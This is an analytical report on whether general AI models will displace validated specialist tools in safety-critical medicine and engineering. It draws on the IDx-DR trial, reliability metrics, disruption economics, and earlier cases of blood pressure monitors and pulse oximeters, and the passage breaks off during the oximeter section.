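# When good-enough general AI models displace specialized systems in safety-critical work

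## What is being replaced, and what counts as good enough

General AI models, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, are trained for many kinds of task, from writing and coding to reading images. Hospitals, engineering firms and members of the public now use them for work once done with specialist tools, which are software or instruments built for one job or profession. Some of that work is safety-critical, meaning that a wrong answer can injure or kill someone. Many specialist tools for such work come with documented evidence of how well they perform. General models lack that evidence for any particular safety-critical use, but they are cheap, quick and often already open on the user's screen, so people may switch to them before they are reliable enough.

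Screening for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina, is one example. A clinic can use IDx-DR, an algorithm that reads photographs of the back of the eye and returns one of three results: more than mild disease detected, not detected, or image quality insufficient. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns in its decision summary, available in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, that the software is "only designed to detect diabetic retinopathy" and does not screen for glaucoma. A clinician can upload the same photographs to a general model, ask about both retinopathy and glaucoma, and then request a referral letter in the patient's language.

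IDx-DR is narrow, but the clinic knows its failure rate. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a study that enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary-care sites, where existing staff took the photographs after four hours of training. Professional photographers then imaged the same patients with better equipment, and a reading centre that could not see the software's output graded those images. The investigators decided in advance that sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the software flags, had to exceed 85%, and that specificity, the share of people without it whom the software clears, had to exceed 82.5%. The results were 87.2% and 90.7%. An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on laboratory images, about ten points higher than in the clinic.

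### Validation and intended use

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines validation as confirmation, by objective evidence, that a product meets the requirements for "a specific intended use or application". The definition comes from an international quality standard. Intended use is the purpose a maker declares for a product, and it largely decides which safety rules apply. Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use* gives the purpose of IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, as detecting more than mild retinopathy in adults aged 22 or older who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. It specifies one camera, the Topcon NW400, and excludes pregnant patients and anyone who reports blurred vision or floaters.

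Each of these restrictions reflects the limits of what the trial tested. The software might work equally well with another camera, but the trial provides no evidence that it would. A general model has no such restrictions because its maker declares no particular clinical or engineering purpose for it, so there are no requirements to test it against. Someone could still run the IDx-DR trial on a general model, and if it passed, that version would be validated for that one use.

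However, it would have to stay the same version. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that evidence about an AI system expires when the model, its document collection or its connected software changes. IDx-DR's maker locked the software before the trial and gave the FDA a protocol stating how large a later change could be before it required a new submission. The makers of general models release new versions every few months, for reasons that have little to do with any one clinic.

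A specialized system's narrow scope can also leave signs of other diseases unflagged. Abràmoff and colleagues noted that six of the 819 patients with complete results had an enlarged optic cup, the hollow at the centre of the optic disc, which IDx-DR did not flag. An enlarged cup is a possible sign of glaucoma, and they estimated that about two of the six had some form of the disease. IDx-DR worked as intended in these patients. A clinician who asked a general model an open question might have learned of the enlarged cups or received a false alarm, but neither rate has been measured.

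### Four kinds of specialist tool

A product may be called "specialist" because of the market it serves, whether or not anyone has validated it. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Rural Spine Care*, a review of medical tools, separates general-purpose systems, specialised decision-support systems and task-specific imaging or predictive models because they differ in evidence and risk. If engineering and reference works are included, a general model might replace four kinds of specialist tool.

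**Regulated medical algorithms** include IDx-DR. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) counted 1,614 devices on the FDA's list of AI products, none of which used generative AI or a large language model as of September 2026. The evidence behind them is uneven. An earlier count, in FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*, found that 1,195 of 1,247 devices (96%) had come through 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, often without a new clinical trial. IDx-DR, the first of its type, took a different route and needed a trial. Some later products also have trials. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective studies of a rival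 system, AEYE-DS, in more than 1,200 patients. Company staff co-wrote both the IDx-DR and AEYE-DS papers, which is common for device trials and a reason to value outside grading of the results.

**Qualified or verified engineering software.** Aircraft makers, for example, use the code generator in Ansys SCADE to turn a model of a control system into flight software. If developers want to skip some checks of the generated code, aviation standards require tool qualification, which is formal evidence from documented requirements and tests that they can trust the tool in that role. Structural-analysis programs more often go through verification, in which the developer runs the program on problems with known exact solutions and compares the answers. Both processes give good grounds for believing that the same correct input will produce the same correct output next year, but neither protects an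 engineer who enters the wrong load.

**Curated reference databases.** Doctors look up doses and treatment advice in works such as UpToDate, whose physician authors and editors write the entries, cite the literature and revise the text as new studies appear. The assurance comes from this editorial process and seldom from a measured error rate, so a curated database may not be validated in the strict sense. Unlike generated text, an entry has the same wording for every reader, so when someone finds an error, the editors can correct it for everybody.

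**Professional products built on language models** look like specialist tools but often contain a general model. According to *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), the clinical product Doctorina used OpenAI's o3 for its doctor role, GPT-5 for its final recommendations, and smaller OpenAI models for translation and follow-up. Other products, such as OpenEvidence, answer doctors' questions from the medical literature, typically by retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model first fetches documents and then answers from them. The FDA had authorised no device powered by a language model by September 2026, so no product of this kind had passed the review that IDx-DR passed. In August the FDA (2026) was still asking for views on how to evaluate generative AI devices.

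Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, observed that promoters of these professional products often present them as safer than general models, although outsiders rarely test them. The tests that do exist have produced conflicting results. Vishwanath and colleagues found that general models outperformed OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, while *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) ranked OpenEvidence above three general models on questions drawn from OpenEvidence itself. Arguments about "specialised AI" go wrong when they group these products with IDx-DR, because a clinic that drops IDx-DR gives up a system whose failure rate has been measured, while a doctor who drops one of these products for a general model may be giving up very little proven safety.

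### Accuracy and reliability

Under the definitions NIST uses, accuracy is the closeness of results to the true values, and reliability is the ability to perform "as required, without failure" for a given time under given conditions, so a tool can be very accurate but unreliable.

Suppose a hospital pharmacy puts the same 10,000 dosing questions to two tools, and each answers 97% correctly. The first tool's 300 errors are scattered and trivial, such as harmless differences in rounding. The second tool's errors all concern patients with kidney failure, for whom the ordinary dose is poisonous, and it gets 300 of the 400 questions about them wrong. A pharmacist who checks 50 random answers from each tool can expect to find one or two errors with either, and will have no reason to prefer the first.

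The second tool is far more dangerous but easier to repair. Once the maker discovers the pattern, they can exclude kidney failure from the intended use, and the tool will make no errors on the remaining questions. To find the pattern, the maker needs a test that deliberately includes enough of the dangerous cases. The IDx-DR investigators did this by recruiting extra patients with poorly controlled blood sugar, who were more likely to have serious disease. The software missed 25 of the 198 patients with more than mild retinopathy, but only one of the 38 whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease. The overall detection rate of 87% does not show that most of the misses were in patients for whom a miss did the least harm.

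Pan and colleagues say that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and evidence gathered under those conditions. They also count a system's behaviour as reliable when it detects that it lacks support for an answer and passes the case to a person. IDx-DR returned "insufficient image quality" for 33 patients, ten of whom had the disease, whereas a tool that always produced an answer would have had to guess.

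For general models, the most direct measurements come from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They split reliability into consistency (the same result on repeated runs), robustness (little loss when wording or conditions change), predictability (confidence that matches success) and safety (limited harm when failures occur). Their measure of consistency shows how much an average can hide. If a model succeeds on task *t* in a fraction *p*ₜ of its runs, its consistency over *T* tasks is

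C = (1/T) × Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

Two models can each be right 80% of the time and have very different values of C. If the first solves the same 80% of tasks on every run and fails the rest on every run, each task contributes 1 and C is 1. If the second solves every task in four runs out of five, each task contributes (0.6)² and C is 0.36. A user can learn which tasks not to give the first model, but can't do this with the second because it might fail on any task.

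Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released over 24 months, five times on each task in two benchmarks, one of general assistant work and one of customer service for an airline. Accuracy rose considerably, but overall reliability rose only a little, improving moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on the assistant tasks. Newer models stated their confidence more accurately and broke fewer rules, but they still varied from run to run, and rewording an instruction could still change the outcome. Neither benchmark involves medicine or engineering, and a language model judged safety, so the results are better evidence of the general pattern than of any clinical risk.

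Even a highly capable model needs a separate assessment of reliability, because high accuracy does not limit how severe its errors are. A model that is right 99% of the time could still make all its errors on patients with kidney failure. The argument that capability makes a separate assessment redundant has some force for consistency, since by the formula above such a model cannot score below 0.96.

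### What general models can do as of December 2026

In February, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI agents could reliably complete coding tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour. The strongest public models now often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI systems have proved mathematical results that had been open for decades. The newest models that Rabanser and colleagues tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors, which may well be more reliable. But Bengio and colleagues also judged that existing techniques reduce failures without yet ensuring the reliability that critical domains require, and solving more problems does not by itself overturn that judgement.

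### Good enough for whom, and replaced in what sense

Few tasks require perfect reliability. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly caught 33%, 34% and 73% of the cases that the same grading scale counted as disease, so a tool that catches 87% improves on ordinary practice. Rabanser and colleagues cite a US target for aircraft of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Professional-grade reliability therefore means failing no more often, across the real range of cases, than the profession or its standards accept for that task. "Good enough" is a looser standard, set by whoever chooses the tool. That person sees the tool's price and speed and the fluency of its answers, but rarely its failure rate on uncommon cases, which helps explain why economists expect worse products to win sometimes.

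A general model can displace a specialist tool or absorb it. Displacement occurs when people stop using the specialist tool for a task and use a general model instead. In absorption, the general model becomes the interface and calls the specialist tool, which still does the calculation. *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for medicine, in which general language models handle the reasoning, specialist models read images and physiological signals, and clinicians take part in the decision. Absorption keeps the validated calculation, but the general model may choose the wrong tool, feed it the wrong numbers or misreport its result, and the tool's own validation covers none of those steps. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure. A language model presents the procedure as current and a technician follows it,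 although no single component appears to have failed.

In other cases, the general model doesn't replace a specialist tool. Fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations, according to Abràmoff and colleagues, and someone who shows a retinal photograph to a chatbot may otherwise have had no examination that year. It is fair to compare the chatbot with no examination for that person, but a clinic that has cancelled its IDx-DR contract should compare it with that system's 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity.

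For each task, then, safety depends on whether general models reach professional-grade reliability before most users of the specialist tool switch to them. If most users switch first, patients or the public bear the extra risk in the meantime. The size of that risk depends partly on whether the user can catch a bad answer. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a system which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but still be unacceptable when it acts alone. An engineer can recalculate a beam by hand, but a primary-care doctor who does not feel able to read a retina has no such check. A general model that is formally only that doctor's assistant is in practice making the diagnosis.

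## Why a worse tool can win: economic theory

Buyers in many industries have adopted cheap or convenient products that were at first worse than the ones they replaced. The best-known explanation comes from Clayton Christensen, a Harvard Business School professor who studied why leading makers of computer disk drives kept losing their markets to newcomers. He called the process disruption.

### Christensen's theory

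Christensen, Raynor and McDonald (2015), in *What Is Disruptive Innovation?*, restated the theory twenty years after its introduction. It has four steps:

1. Established firms, or incumbents, keep improving their products for their most demanding and profitable customers. The products come to exceed what many other customers need, which Christensen calls overshooting.
2. An entrant offers something worse on the main measure of performance but cheaper or easier to use. It starts either with the least demanding customers or with people who previously bought nothing. Personal photocopiers, for example, first sold to small users such as school librarians, who had been making do with carbon paper.
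3. Incumbents put up little fight for these customers because the profits are low. Entrants then compete with one another on price, and the best of them escape by improving their products and moving upmarket.
4. Mainstream customers switch once the new product is good enough for them.

Christensen and colleagues stress that mainstream customers usually don't switch to a cheaper product until its quality satisfies them. This is reassuring only if their standard matches what safety requires.

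In an earlier article, *Will Disruptive Innovations Cure Health Care?*, Christensen, Bohmer and Kenagy (2000) applied the theory to medicine. They argued that American hospitals and medical schools had overshot what most patients needed, because they prepared for the hardest cases while most illness is fairly straightforward. They sorted medical work into three levels: applying rules, recognising patterns and solving open-ended problems. As science moved diseases towards the rule-based level, they expected nurses and generalists with better tools to take over work from specialists. Angioplasty, which widens a blocked artery with a balloon, followed this path. It began with the easiest cases and was much less effective than bypass surgery, but it improved until it replaced surgery for many patients.

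Doctors could limit angioplasty to easy cases while it improved, but nothing similar limits a general AI model, since users can ask about a sore throat or a drug dose in kidney failure in the same chat window.

The article also describes glasses, costing about $5, that patients adjust themselves by squeezing a rubber bulb until an eye chart looks sharp. Eye professionals objected that glaucoma might go undetected. Christensen and colleagues called the concern reasonable but thought the answer was to find new ways to detect serious disease. Until someone does, patients who use the glasses can see clearly but miss a glaucoma check they may not have known they were getting.

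### Is general AI disruptive in the strict sense?

Christensen's definition of disruption is narrower than everyday usage. In a 2015 article, he and his colleagues argue that Uber did not disrupt taxis, because it launched in a city with plenty of them, sold to people who already used them, and was usually at least as good. They class most of what Uber did as "sustaining" innovation, meaning improvement in the eyes of existing customers.

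General AI fits the definition in part. It has a foothold among people who would otherwise have had no eye examination, and it lacks a documented failure rate, which is what a screening clinic most needs. But the theory describes a small company challenging larger ones, and OpenAI and Google are far larger than any maker of retinal software. General models may also simply be better and cheaper than products such as OpenEvidence, as Vishwanath and colleagues' tests suggested, in which case no special theory is needed to explain their success.

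*Disruptive Innovation* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) treats disruptiveness as relative, so the same innovation can disrupt one incumbent but not another. In the 2015 account, the iPhone was a sustaining innovation among smartphones but disrupted the laptop as a way of reaching the internet. Similarly, general AI is closer to being disruptive to IDx-DR than to OpenEvidence.

Disruption theory predicts that incumbents will usually defeat a newcomer that goes straight for their main customers. Only 6% of the disk-drive entrants that tried this succeeded, but Uber did too. Christensen and colleagues attribute much of its success to regulation, because many cities controlled fares and entry, so taxi firms had rarely innovated and could not respond quickly. Regulation also limits makers of medical algorithms, who cannot change their products as freely as general-model companies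 can.

### The period of exposure

An invented example shows what happens when users' standards are looser than safety requires. Suppose a general model gets 8% of cases wrong in year 0 and its error rate halves each year, so that after *t* years it is

e(t) = 8% × 2⁻ᵗ

Suppose users accept an error rate of 5%, but safety requires 0.1%, which the specialist tool just meets. The general model reaches 4% in year 1, and everyone switches to it. Its error rate falls to 0.125% in year 6, which is still slightly too high, and to about 0.06% in year 7, which meets the safety standard. For the six years between the switch and year 7, users rely on a tool that makes more errors than safety allows.

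If *h* is the time the error rate takes to halve, *a* the rate users accept and *s* the rate safety requires, the period lasts

h × log₂(a / s)

or about 5.6 years here, which becomes six because the example moves in whole years. The starting error rate does not appear in the formula. A better first version brings both dates forward equally, provided that it starts out worse than users will accept.

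With 100,000 cases a year, the general model makes 7,875 errors over the six years, while the specialist tool would have made 600. More than half of the roughly 7,300 extra errors occur in the first year after the switch. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Users switch | Model is safe | Exposure | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | Year 1 | Year 7 | 6 years | 7,300 |
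| Users accept only 1% | Year 3 | Year 7 | 4 years | 1,500 |
| Users notice one error in four | Year 0 | Year 7 | 7 years | 15,200 |
| Error rate halves every six months | Year 1 | Year 4 | 3 years | 2,300 |
| Error rate halves every two years | Year 2 | Year 13 | 11 years | 12,300 |
| Error rate stops falling at 0.5% | Year 1 | Never | No end | 6,700 in three years, then 400 a year |

Users who notice only one error in four mistake an 8% error rate for 2% and switch immediately, which doubles the extra errors. Waiting two years longer than in the original example avoids about four-fifths of the extra errors. A safety standard ten times as strict would add three years of exposure but only about 600 extra errors, because the model is already fairly reliable by then. Unless improvement stalls, the date of the switch therefore matters more than how long the final improvements take.

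Stalling is a realistic possibility. In Rabanser and colleagues' tests, reliability lagged behind accuracy, so the most dangerous errors may not become less common even if the average error rate falls quickly.

The example also leaves things out. Real users switch gradually and catch some errors, and errors differ in the harm they do.

### Why users stop paying for reliability

Some users would accept 5% even if they knew the specialist tool was better. The strategy scholar Ron Adner explained this kind of choice from the demand side in *When Are Technologies Disruptive?* (2002). In Adner's model, each customer has a minimum level of performance, below which a product is useless to them at any price. Improvements beyond that level still have value, but each is worth less than the last. A clinic might pay $15 more per reading to cut errors from 8% to 4%, but only $1 more to cut them from 0.2%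 to 0.1%. If the specialist tool costs $10 more per reading, the clinic will drop it once the remaining difference in quality is worth less than that.

Adner also asked when two technologies that began with different customers come to compete. This depends partly on preference overlap, the extent to which one group of customers values improvements made for the other, and preference symmetry, whether that overlap is about equally strong in both directions. With little overlap, each technology stays in its own market, and with strong, symmetric overlap, each enters the other's. Disruption becomes likely when the overlap is lopsided, as it seems to be for general AI. A clinic benefits when a general model built for a mass market gets better at reading images or explaining its answers, but someone drafting a contract gains nothing when IDx-DR gets better at reading photographs from one retinal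 camera.

Adner and Zemsky's *Disruptive Technologies and the Emergence of Competition* (2005) uses a formal model to show that the threat of disruption depends on how fast the technologies advance, how many firms use each one, how large the market segments are, and whether firms can charge different customers different prices. The last two factors favour general AI. Its mass market is much larger than any clinical one, and its makers already offer the same models through free accounts, subscriptions and business contracts, so they can charge hospitals a low price without lowering it for everyone else.

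### When specialization pays

General technologies do not always beat specialized ones. In the early twentieth century, the Hamilton-Beach Company sold a universal home motor for $11.50 that could drive a sewing machine and other household appliances. Today each appliance has its own motor. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) argues that computers instead moved from specialized to general-purpose because general-purpose chips improved much faster than motors.

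They modelled the choice facing a buyer of chips, who can pay for one fast specialized chip or spend the same money on a series of general chips, each better than the last. The specialized chip pays when

Pₛ / Pᵤ ≥ (eʳᵀ − 1) / (rT), with r = ln(1 + λ)

Here Pₛ/Pᵤ is how many times faster the specialized chip is at the start, λ is the yearly improvement in general chips, and T is how many years of general chips the same money would buy. The right-hand side is the average performance of the general chips over those years, relative to the first general chip.

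T depends on the size of the market, because a specialized chip's design cost falls on fewer buyers:

T = (m / 2) × (1 + F / (κN))

In this formula, m is how long a buyer keeps each general chip (four years), F is the fixed cost of the specialized design ($30 million), κ is the cost of making one chip ($50), and N is the number sold. If the maker sells 167,000 specialized chips, the design cost is about $180 per chip, and T is 9.2 years. General chips that improve by 48% a year average ten times their starting performance over that period, so the specialized chip has to be ten times as fast to be worth buying.

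General chips did improve by 48% a year, per dollar, from 2000 to 2004. From 2008 to 2013 the rate was 8%, and much smaller markets could then support a specialized design:

| Initial speed advantage | Chips needed at 48% a year | Chips needed at 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

The fixed cost of a medical algorithm includes development, clinical trials and regulatory submissions. In the economic model, tools for rare diseases or unusual engineering problems are the most vulnerable because they have few users to share that cost. Their position can also deteriorate quickly, since each user who leaves for a general AI model raises the cost per remaining user, while the general model's revenue funds its next improvement. Thompson and Spanuth describe the same feedback working against general-purpose chips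 once their progress slowed.

They add that the cost of switching slows movement in both directions. At their estimate of $11 per line of code, rewriting a 100,000-line program for a specialized chip costs about $1 million, and users who have paid that are reluctant to go back. A hospital that has retrained its staff to use a general model would have a similar reason to keep it, even after learning that the old tool was safer.

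The analogy with chips has two weaknesses. First, buyers can measure a chip's speed, but general AI has no single rate of improvement. λ may be high for accuracy and low for reliability, and the two values can lead to opposite choices. Second, the formula adds up performance over time, so excellent results in year 9 make up for poor ones in year 1, which a minimum safety standard does not allow.

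### Specialization against scale

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, make a broader case for specialized AI. They begin with the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which states that no single learning method is best for every possible problem. They add that resources are finite, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks should outperform one that spreads the same effort over many. Finally, they argue that markets select for performance, and that models too costly, unreliable or inaccurate for important work will see little use.

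The theorem is weaker support for specialist tools than it may seem, because it covers all possible problems, including ones with no pattern, while real tasks share a great deal of structure. A model that has learned to read English and do arithmetic has already learned much of what it needs to calculate a dose. The argument from finite resources is sound when budgets are equal, but the developers of general models spend far more than the makers of most specialist tools. The argument from market selection is limited because buyers can select only for the qualities they can see.

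A well-known case from finance illustrates the opposing argument from scale. Hasan, Oettl and Samila (2025), in *From Model Design to Organizational Design*, recount how BloombergGPT, a 2023 model trained largely on financial data, beat the general model GPT-3 on financial tasks. The larger GPT-4 then beat BloombergGPT at its own speciality while remaining general. Hasan and colleagues describe the trade-off with an illustrative formula,

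S = 1 − (Aᵅ + Gᵅ)ᵝ

where A is accuracy, G is generality, S is simplicity, and α and β are positive constants that set the shape of the curve. If simplicity stays fixed, a gain in generality costs accuracy. A developer who accepts a more complex system can increase both, which is how the article explains GPT-4.

The chat interface hides most of the complexity of using a general model from users. Hasan and colleagues argue that this complexity shifts to the organization, which has to supply the data controls, compliance work and expert oversight. They still judge that specialized systems suit high-stakes work in a single domain. Their argument implies that a general model's price is lower than its full cost to a hospital, and that a hospital that compares only prices will switch too early.

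Scale, then, can overcome a specialist tool's advantage in accuracy, and in finance it did, but it does not supply validation.

### How well the theory fits its own cases

In *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015), Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested Christensen's theory on 77 cases that Christensen and Raynor had used as examples in two books. They surveyed and interviewed at least one expert on each case. To avoid leading the experts, they did not mention disruption until the end of the conversation. They then checked each case for four elements of the theory.

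| Element of the theory | Cases in which experts doubted or rejected it |
|---|---|
| Incumbents were steadily improving their products | 24 (31%) |
| Incumbents overshot customers' needs | 60 (78%) |
| Incumbents were able to respond | 30 (39%) |
| Incumbents floundered as a result | 29 (38%) |

Only seven cases (9%) had all four elements, and overshooting was the least supported of the four. When interviewers asked whether surgery had overshot patients' needs before less invasive procedures arrived, a physician asked if that would mean "too little risk of death?" The same objection applies to any safety-critical tool, because extra reliability does not harm patients.

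However, incumbents often floundered without overshooting. They floundered in 48 of the 77 cases, and the experts saw overshooting in only 17, so at least 31 incumbents floundered without it. King and Baatartogtokh point to other causes, including old pension and labour costs, new economies of scale, and the number of entrants. The argument that nobody has too much safety is therefore a poor reason to expect specialist AI tools to survive.

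The study also records that Christensen and Raynor wrongly predicted in 2003 that ultrasound would displace X-ray imaging. Computed tomography and magnetic resonance imaging improved so much that ultrasound remained in specialized uses such as prenatal care.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Debating Disruptive Innovation* published responses from three experts. Christensen had already answered earlier statistical critics by saying their measures were too blunt and asking for closer study of individual cases, which King and Baatartogtokh attempted. According to the 2015 restatement, research in many industries has validated the theory's key elements, and failed disrupters only show the limits of where it applies. In 2018, Christensen and colleagues described how anomalies had led to refinements of the theory, such as adding new-market footholds to account for entrants that had not started at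 the low end.

King and Baatartogtokh's results rest on expert opinion, and other experts might have judged some cases differently. But Christensen and Raynor chose the cases, and changing a few disputed judgements would not turn seven cases into a majority. The theory also becomes hard to refute when its proponents treat each anomaly as a reason to refine it. King and Baatartogtokh recommend using it as a warning about what may happen, and it can hardly support more than that in a forecast about AI.

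### What changes in safety-critical markets

Markets for medical and engineering tools differ from those for disk drives, partly because the law often sets a minimum standard. If regulators enforced the 0.1% standard in the invented example, they would eliminate the exposure, but they would also keep the general model for seven years from people who had no other tool. The health-care article emphasises this kind of harm. It describes an entrepreneur with a portable X-ray machine priced at a tenth of the usual amount. Established companies turned the entrepreneur away, and regulators, radiologists, insurers and hospitals would probably have resisted the machine too. As a compromise, Christensen and colleagues suggested letting non-specialists read X-rays in their own offices if they sent every image to a centre where radiologists checked the diagnosis. That would work for AI too, but only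 while enough specialists remain to check the results.

General models may also escape a legal minimum altogether, because their makers declare no medical purpose.

Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, can protect patients where no minimum applies. Suppose the general model saves a clinic $20 per case, and each error does $10,000 of harm. A clinic that pays for all the harm will tolerate an extra error rate of up to 20/10,000, or 0.2 percentage points. The specialist tool's error rate is 0.1%, so the clinic will switch once the general model's rate falls to 0.3%. In the example, that happens in year 5 and exposes patients to extra errors for two years. If patients can trace only a tenth of the errors, the clinic pays for only a tenth of the harm. It will then tolerate an extra 2 percentage points and switch in year 2, exposing patients for five years.

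Concern about liability may slow the switch in practice. Rothschild, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *From Augmentation to Reconstruction*, expect most firms to keep AI agents in advisory roles until monitoring, incident response and liability rules become routine. Their article, from Microsoft Research, is about business in general rather than medicine.

Christensen's theory also assumes that customers choose for themselves. In medicine, a hospital or insurer may choose the tool, while a clinician uses it and the patient bears the risk. The health-care article warns of "disaster" if anyone forces cheaper technology on clinicians or patients. In its example, an insurer makes heart specialists use a basic portable ultrasound machine instead of their usual equipment, and they miss something important. The same machine would improve care in a generalist's office, where the alternative is a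 stethoscope. Free choice is a safeguard in this example because a heart specialist can see that the portable image is poorer, but a doctor who compares two fluent paragraphs about a drug interaction may see no difference.

Experience may not correct the choice, because the failures that matter are rare. In the invented example, a clinician with 500 cases a year would meet about 20 errors in year 1 and two or three in year 4. With a tool that met the safety standard, the clinician would meet one every two years. The clinician might notice 20 errors, but could hardly tell the year 4 model from a safe one even if every error came to light, and many do not. For example, a patient whose retinopathy the software missed may lose some sight years later and go to a different clinic, and the clinic that chose the software may never hear of it.

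## Earlier cases: convenient instruments that replaced more accurate ones

Hospitals, airlines and public-health agencies have often replaced an accurate instrument with one that was cheaper, quicker or easier to use. Researchers and regulators have documented five such changes in detail, involving blood pressure, blood oxygen, blood sugar, aircraft charts and COVID-19 test results. Christensen's theory predicts that users switch once a new product satisfies them. In some of these cases, users were satisfied for years before anyone showed that the new instrument worked poorly for certain people.

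### Automatic blood pressure monitors

The traditional way to measure blood pressure requires a trained observer, who inflates a cuff around the patient's arm, lets the air out slowly and listens to the artery through a stethoscope. The observer reads the pressure from a column of mercury when the sounds start and when they stop, which is why doctors still use millimetres of mercury (mmHg) as the unit. This is the reference method when done correctly, but that is difficult.

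An automatic blood pressure monitor works at the press of a button. It senses pulsations in the cuff, estimates the average pressure from the point where they are strongest, and calculates the upper and lower pressures from that. *Current status of the use of validated home blood pressure monitoring devices*, a Korean study, notes that each manufacturer keeps its formula secret and that the formulas are not interchangeable. Each design therefore needs testing against readings taken by human observers.

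*The urgency to regulate validation of automated blood pressure measuring devices* (Sharman, Ordunez and colleagues, 2022) estimates that 75–80% of the automatic monitors on sale worldwide lack evidence of adequate validation. The market may include more than 3,500 models from at least 450 manufacturers. Validation takes time and money, some monitors would fail, and most regulators do not require validation before sale, according to *How to find and use validated blood pressure measuring devices* (Picone, Padwal and colleagues, 2022). Price also gives buyers a reason to choose an unvalidated monitor. CSPI's *Not all blood pressure monitors are validated* puts the typical price of an arm monitor at about $65 with validation and $30 without.

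Counting models overstates how many people use an unvalidated monitor, because validated models tend to sell better. In the Korean study, 32.7% of models had passed validation, but 51.5% of patients used a validated one. *Home blood pressure monitors owned by participants*, which surveyed people in a large British trial, found that only 18.7% of those who reported their model had one without clear evidence of validation. People who volunteer for a blood pressure trial may choose monitors more carefully than most.

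Tests of accuracy have had mixed results. Sharman and colleagues cite a Canadian study in which unvalidated monitors differed from a careful measurement by more than 5 mmHg in 69% of patients and by more than 10 mmHg in 36%. In central England, 76% of patients' own monitors passed every test in *Accuracy of blood-pressure monitors owned by patients with hypertension (ACCU-RATE study)*, although 40% of the testable monitors had no validation. The English researchers tested the cuffs and compared each monitor's pressure gauge with a calibrated one, but they did not test the secret formula, which matters only when the cuff is on someone's arm. *Validation testing of five home blood pressure monitoring devices* tested American monitors on human subjects. Three failed and two passed, so an unvalidated monitor may be accurate, but its owner has no way to know.

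Errors of this size can change who receives treatment. *Implications of Inaccurate Blood Pressure Measurement on Hypertension Prevalence* modelled what would happen in Canada if monitors read 10 mmHg too high. The apparent rate of high blood pressure would rise to about 43% among men and 32% among women, and about 3.5 million people might receive drugs they did not need. That is an upper bound, since the model assumes the same error for everyone.

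Better ways to check the accuracy of blood pressure monitors have been available for decades. The British Hypertension Society published a revised test protocol in 1993, and a "universal" standard, ISO 81060-2, followed in 2018. The standard requires monitors for general use to be tested on people over 12 with a wide range of arm sizes and blood pressures, including at least 30% men and 30% women. Children and pregnant women need separate tests. Picone and colleagues describe seven online lists where buyers can look up monitors that have passed.

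Despite all this, shops still sell untested monitors. Sharman and colleagues report that many clinicians do not know that most models lack validation, almost two decades after the World Health Organization first recommended using only validated monitors. In 2024, researchers found 54 models on sale at Australian pharmacies. According to *Lack of validated blood pressure devices for use in pregnancy*, 40 had no evidence of validation and only four had passed a test for pregnancy.

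### Pulse oximeters

A laboratory can measure blood oxygen directly, but this requires drawing blood from an artery with a needle, and the result describes only one moment. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger, shines light through it and continuously estimates oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. Hospital staff commonly use this reading to decide how much oxygen to give.

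Skin pigment can affect a pulse oximeter's reading. Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*, which summarises an article by Michael Lipnick and colleagues, dates the first reports of problems in people with darker skin to nearly 40 years ago. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* credits a 2005 study with the first evidence that some oximeters read too high in healthy volunteers with dark skin. Either way, the warning came many years before most hospitals took notice.

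In 2020, researchers at the University of Michigan used hospital records to measure the problem. They compared oximeter readings with arterial samples taken within ten minutes of them, and counted how often the sample showed a saturation below 88% when the oximeter showed 92–96%, a range that would reassure most clinicians.

| Records | Black patients | White patients | Both groups combined |
|---|---|---|---|
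| University of Michigan Hospital, 2020 | 88 of 749 (11.7%) | 99 of 2,778 (3.6%) | 5.3% |
| Intensive care at 178 hospitals, 2014–15 | 160 of 939 (17.0%) | 546 of 8,795 (6.2%) | 7.3% |

In both sets of records, the oximeter missed low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. A hospital that audited only the combined rate would have found 5% or 7%, depending on the set of records, and could not have seen this difference.

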